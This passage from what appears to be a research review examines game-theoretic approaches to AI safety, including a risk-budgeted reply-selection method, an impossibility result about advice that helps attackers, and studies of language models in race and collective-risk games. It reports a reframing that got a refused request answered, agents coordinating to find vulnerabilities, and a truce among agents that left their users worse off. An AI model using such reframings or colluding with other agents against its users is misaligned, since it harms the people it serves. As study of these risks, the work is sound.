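They derive the rule from a game in which the assistant doesn't know whether the user is honest or malicious. With some probability only helpfulness counts, and otherwise the assistant is penalized for exceeding the budget. If the penalty is large enough, the game's solution is the program above. The idea comes from safe refinement in poker, and the fallback corresponds to the blueprint. But the user makes no move in the final program, so the program limits the average risk score, not what a hostile user could do with a reply.

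### Noisy risk scores

In most of the tests, the risk scores came from the model. The program prompted it to judge whether a reply was potentially harmful and took the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "yes". Averaging these logarithms can understate a large risk. Suppose the model gives one reply a 50% chance of being harmful and another a 0.1% chance. Choosing each reply half the time produces a harmful one about 25% of the time, but the averaged logarithms correspond to a chance of only 2.2%.

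The risk scores can also be wrong. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that if no score is off by more than ε, the true average stays within T when the program uses a budget of T − 2ε. The factor is 2 because the fallback's score may be wrong too. In the example with T = 0.4, errors of up to 0.1 reduce the budget to 0.2, and the program always suggests baking soda. If errors could exceed 0.2, no reply would qualify and the program would refuse. The guarantee requires a known limit on the error, and no such limit is known when a model judges its own replies.

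The best mix usually uses the whole budget, so a small error in one score can change which replies the program selects. For three of the four benchmarks, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh therefore replaced the limit with a penalty that rises steeply around T. This version is more stable, but it can exceed the budget.

They compared the method with six ways of ranking candidates by how likely or how correct the model considers them. The benchmarks were HHH (221 multiple-choice questions on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite false answers), SafetyBench (multiple-choice safety questions) and SORRY-Bench (440 unsafe requests, each with 16 ready-made replies that people have labelled). Across five models, the method was best or tied for best in 14 of 20 comparisons. On SORRY-Bench, which kept the hard limit, it selected replies that fulfilled the unsafe request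 this often:

| Model | Best other method | Safety Game |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 27.2% | 5.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 29.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.9% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.0% | 41.5% |

The last model is the smallest, and its risk scores were poor. With GPT-OSS-20B, the best other method mostly picked flat refusals, which are safe but unhelpful.

None of the six alternatives was built for safety, so a comparison with simple filters is fairer. When both used risk scores from Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, the method chose a safe reply for 419 of the 440 requests, compared with 338 for the best filter. The classifier's scores for the extra safe replies were inconclusive, but people had judged those replies harmless. All of these models are small, and the tests cover single replies, not conversations.

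### Advice that an attacker can read

A risk score is assigned to a reply, but the harm may depend on who reads it. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they wrote that they suspected a coworker of planning this against them, it listed tactics to watch for. A malicious user can send the second message too. Could a sufficiently capable AI find advice that helps only an honest user?

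Their model has three players. A defender and an attacker play a zero-sum game, and an AI with more computing power gives advice. The main theorem proves that the following can't all be true:

- In every game, the advice lets the defender find her maximin strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his own optimal strategy.
- Both players can read and interpret the same advice.

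Any two of them are compatible. The AI could advise the defender privately, publish its advice, or say nothing.

The proof relies on how much the defender's optimal strategy reveals about the attacker's. Suppose a defender can guard one of two doors, and loses 3 if the attacker enters through door A unguarded and 1 if he enters through door B unguarded. Her maximin strategy is to guard A with probability 3/4. The attacker's optimal strategy makes her two choices equally good, so if he attacks A with probability q, then 3q = 1 − q and q = 1/4. In a large game, the hard part is finding which actions are worth using. The defender's strategy identifies them, so the attacker only has to solve a set of linear equations.

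The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve linear equations and every problem the defender can solve. It also assumes that there are no secret keys and no context that would tell the AI who is asking. It covers only games without the kinds of ties that would give the equations several solutions. The result is interesting only if solving these games from scratch is harder than solving linear equations, which computer scientists believe but haven't proved.

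The result gives little information about how much harm public advice does. A defender who follows her maximin strategy keeps her security level whatever the attacker learns. In the example, she loses 0.75 on average whichever door he attacks, but could lose 1.5 if she guarded each door half the time. Public advice can therefore leave her better off than no advice, and the attacker benefits mainly when she ignores it.

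Mattsson and colleagues also study an AI whose advantage is knowing a fact rather than having more computing power. In one game, a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure worth 1, which they share if both find it or neither does. Telling only the defender where it is raises her average payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, while telling both leaves each with 1/2. In some other games, the AI can help the defender without helping the attacker by revealing part of what it knows, but not by revealing everything.

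### How models play without a constraint

Much of the research on language models in games records what the models choose without enforcing a safety level. The benchmark *GT-HarmBench* contains 1,535 scenarios based on a public database of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

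In each scenario, two copies of the same model play one of six small games. The socially best outcome is the one with the highest combined payoff. Fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, failed to reach it in 39% of cases. The table shows how often they reached it.

| Game | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Battle of the Sexes (both want to match but prefer different options) | 47% | 23% | 68% |
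| Stag Hunt | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Chicken | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| Coordination (both want to match) | 80% | 50% | 92% |
| No Conflict | 100% | 96% | 100% |

A failure on this measure can still be safe in the game-theoretic sense. The benchmark counts the maximin choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt as failures, including Grok's choice in the weapons scenario. The 39% therefore measures how often models miss the best joint result, not how often they break a safety level, since they were given no safety level to meet.

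The description of the game had a large effect on what models chose. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories made models choose the socially best action 10.6 percentage points less often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. When given only the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with no story, models defected about 91% of the time. Shuffling the options in Coordination lowered success by 10.5 points, so some of the apparent coordination came from picking the option listed first.

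The researchers then changed the games by adding text to the prompts and tested six models. A trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player helped most, raising the share of socially best outcomes by 31 percentage points, from 62%. Binding contracts added only 3 points. Messages, side payments and penalties for breaking an agreement fell in between.

In Chicken, contracts raised the share of games that ended in a crash from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. Models that were told the other side would swerve often went straight. The mediator avoids this problem by telling each player only its own part, as in the version of Chicken discussed earlier. These results depend on the models believing the prompt, and a real mediator would have to earn that trust.

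### Agents that share an environment

In an August 2026 study, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, let agents act in shared computer systems instead of describing a game to them. According to ZenML's *Multiagent AI Systems in Production*, the team ran the study because individual agents are improving fast, but researchers still understand little about what happens when many of them interact.

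In one experiment, 45 agents in a closed test environment could post to a common forum. They organised themselves into a tournament and found 266 software vulnerabilities, compared with 21 for agents working alone, according to The Agentic Engineer (2026), a newsletter. A safety test of a single agent would greatly underestimate what such a group can do, whether it is defending or attacking.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes another experiment, in which three copies of Claude had contradictory tasks on the same server. As the title indicates, the agents' truce didn't protect the people they worked for. A benchmark that counts only the agents' payoffs could record such a truce as a success.

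### Racing to develop AI

If models weigh safety against reward, their choices should change as the danger grows. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used a game to test whether people's choices change this way. Two players each run a company and choose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5. Unsafe also earns more each round, whatever the rival does.

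The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100, and tied players share it. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is the maximum risk, set at 10%, 60% or 90%, times the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table shows how often each group chose Unsafe. (The figures for people leave out the first round.)

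| Players | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

People barely responded to the risk. They chose Unsafe slightly less often at 60% than at 10%, and no less often at 90%. Their rival's last move mattered more, since the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the rival chose it. The two GPT models hardly responded to the risk either, while the Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as it rose. Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly and chose Unsafe almost always at 10% and almost never at 90%.

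A rate of Unsafe play that barely changes with risk isn't necessarily a mistake, because a little Unsafe play raises the expected payoff at every risk level. In a nine-round race against a rival that always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59. Choosing Unsafe in a single round wins the race and earns 110.4 if there is no setback. At the highest risk level, the chance of a setback is 10%, so the expected payoff is about 99. The total rate of Unsafe play is therefore weak evidence of whether a player understood the danger.

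Pham and colleagues separately tested how well the small model Qwen2.5-7B understood the game. It was correct 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% when updating the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected payoffs. They didn't run this full test on the models in the table, which may do better.

Wording also affected play. The same small model played the same game described through different stories, with the letters P and Q replacing the words "Safe" and "Unsafe". When P meant Safe, the stories changed the rate of Unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points compared with an abstract description, but they made no difference when Q meant Safe.

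Telling a model about its company executive's attitude to risk had an even larger effect. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played. The models were following an instruction, so their choices don't reveal a stable attitude to risk of their own.

### Sharing the cost of avoiding a disaster

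In the race, the danger threatens only the winner, but in the game studied in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), it threatens the whole group. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, players keep their remaining units. Otherwise, everyone loses theirs with probability p.

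Meeting the target exactly costs each player 20 units and leaves them with 20. Contributing nothing leaves them with an average of 40(1 − p). A group that wants the highest average payoff should therefore contribute only if p is above one half. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups never reached the target when the risk was 10%, and reached it in half of their games when the risk was 90%.

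Five models played with copies of themselves at 11 risk levels. Four of them contributed almost the same amount at every positive risk, and each model's average contribution differed by at most 0.2 units between risks below and above one half. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually gave far more than its share. The next table shows average contributions per player when there was no risk, and when the prompt also said that only the player's own cash payoff mattered.

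| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With no risk, contributing costs the player money and protects nobody, yet under the original prompt only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped contributing. That prompt said the group "must" reach the target. Neutral wording made little difference, but stating the goal had a larger effect. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at 10% risk to the full share at 90%.

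Some models may have been able to identify the better plan but not followed it when they played. When the researchers asked them separately which plan paid more on average, three of the five (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) usually chose correctly, and their answers differed between low and high risk. Their contributions under the original prompt were the same at both risk levels.

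A fixed contribution of exactly 20 is also fragile. Groups of six Gemini players reached the target every time, but when one was replaced with Qwen3-235B, groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributes 2 units a round but nothing in the last. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 could make up the shortfall because they gave slightly more than necessary. A group that has to meet a safety level with unfamiliar partners needs some margin above it.

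### Looking for a safety level in a model's choices

Under the original prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna played much like an agent with a worst-case floor. Suppose such an agent must end with at least 20 units whenever a disaster is possible, and expects each partner to contribute 20. It must then contribute 20 at any positive risk, but need not contribute anything when the risk is zero. Huynh and colleagues point out that strong risk aversion or a habit of splitting costs evenly could also explain full contributions at low risk.

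The sentence about cash payoffs helps separate these explanations. At a risk of 10%, it cut GPT-5.6 Luna's contribution from about 20 units to 7.7, so any floor the model had did not hold once the prompt stated a different goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed about 20 with the same sentence. This fits a firm floor better, but both models had also contributed 20 under the original prompt when there was nothing to protect, which fits a habit.

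A more direct test would keep the danger fixed and raise the reward for accepting it. An agent with a required safety level would refuse however large the reward, while one that trades safety against reward would accept the danger once the reward was large enough. Researchers would need to repeat the test with different stories, labels and orders of options, since each has changed models' choices in otherwise identical games. They would also need to test models in real tasks, because a model that refuses a described risk may still take a similar one when it acts.
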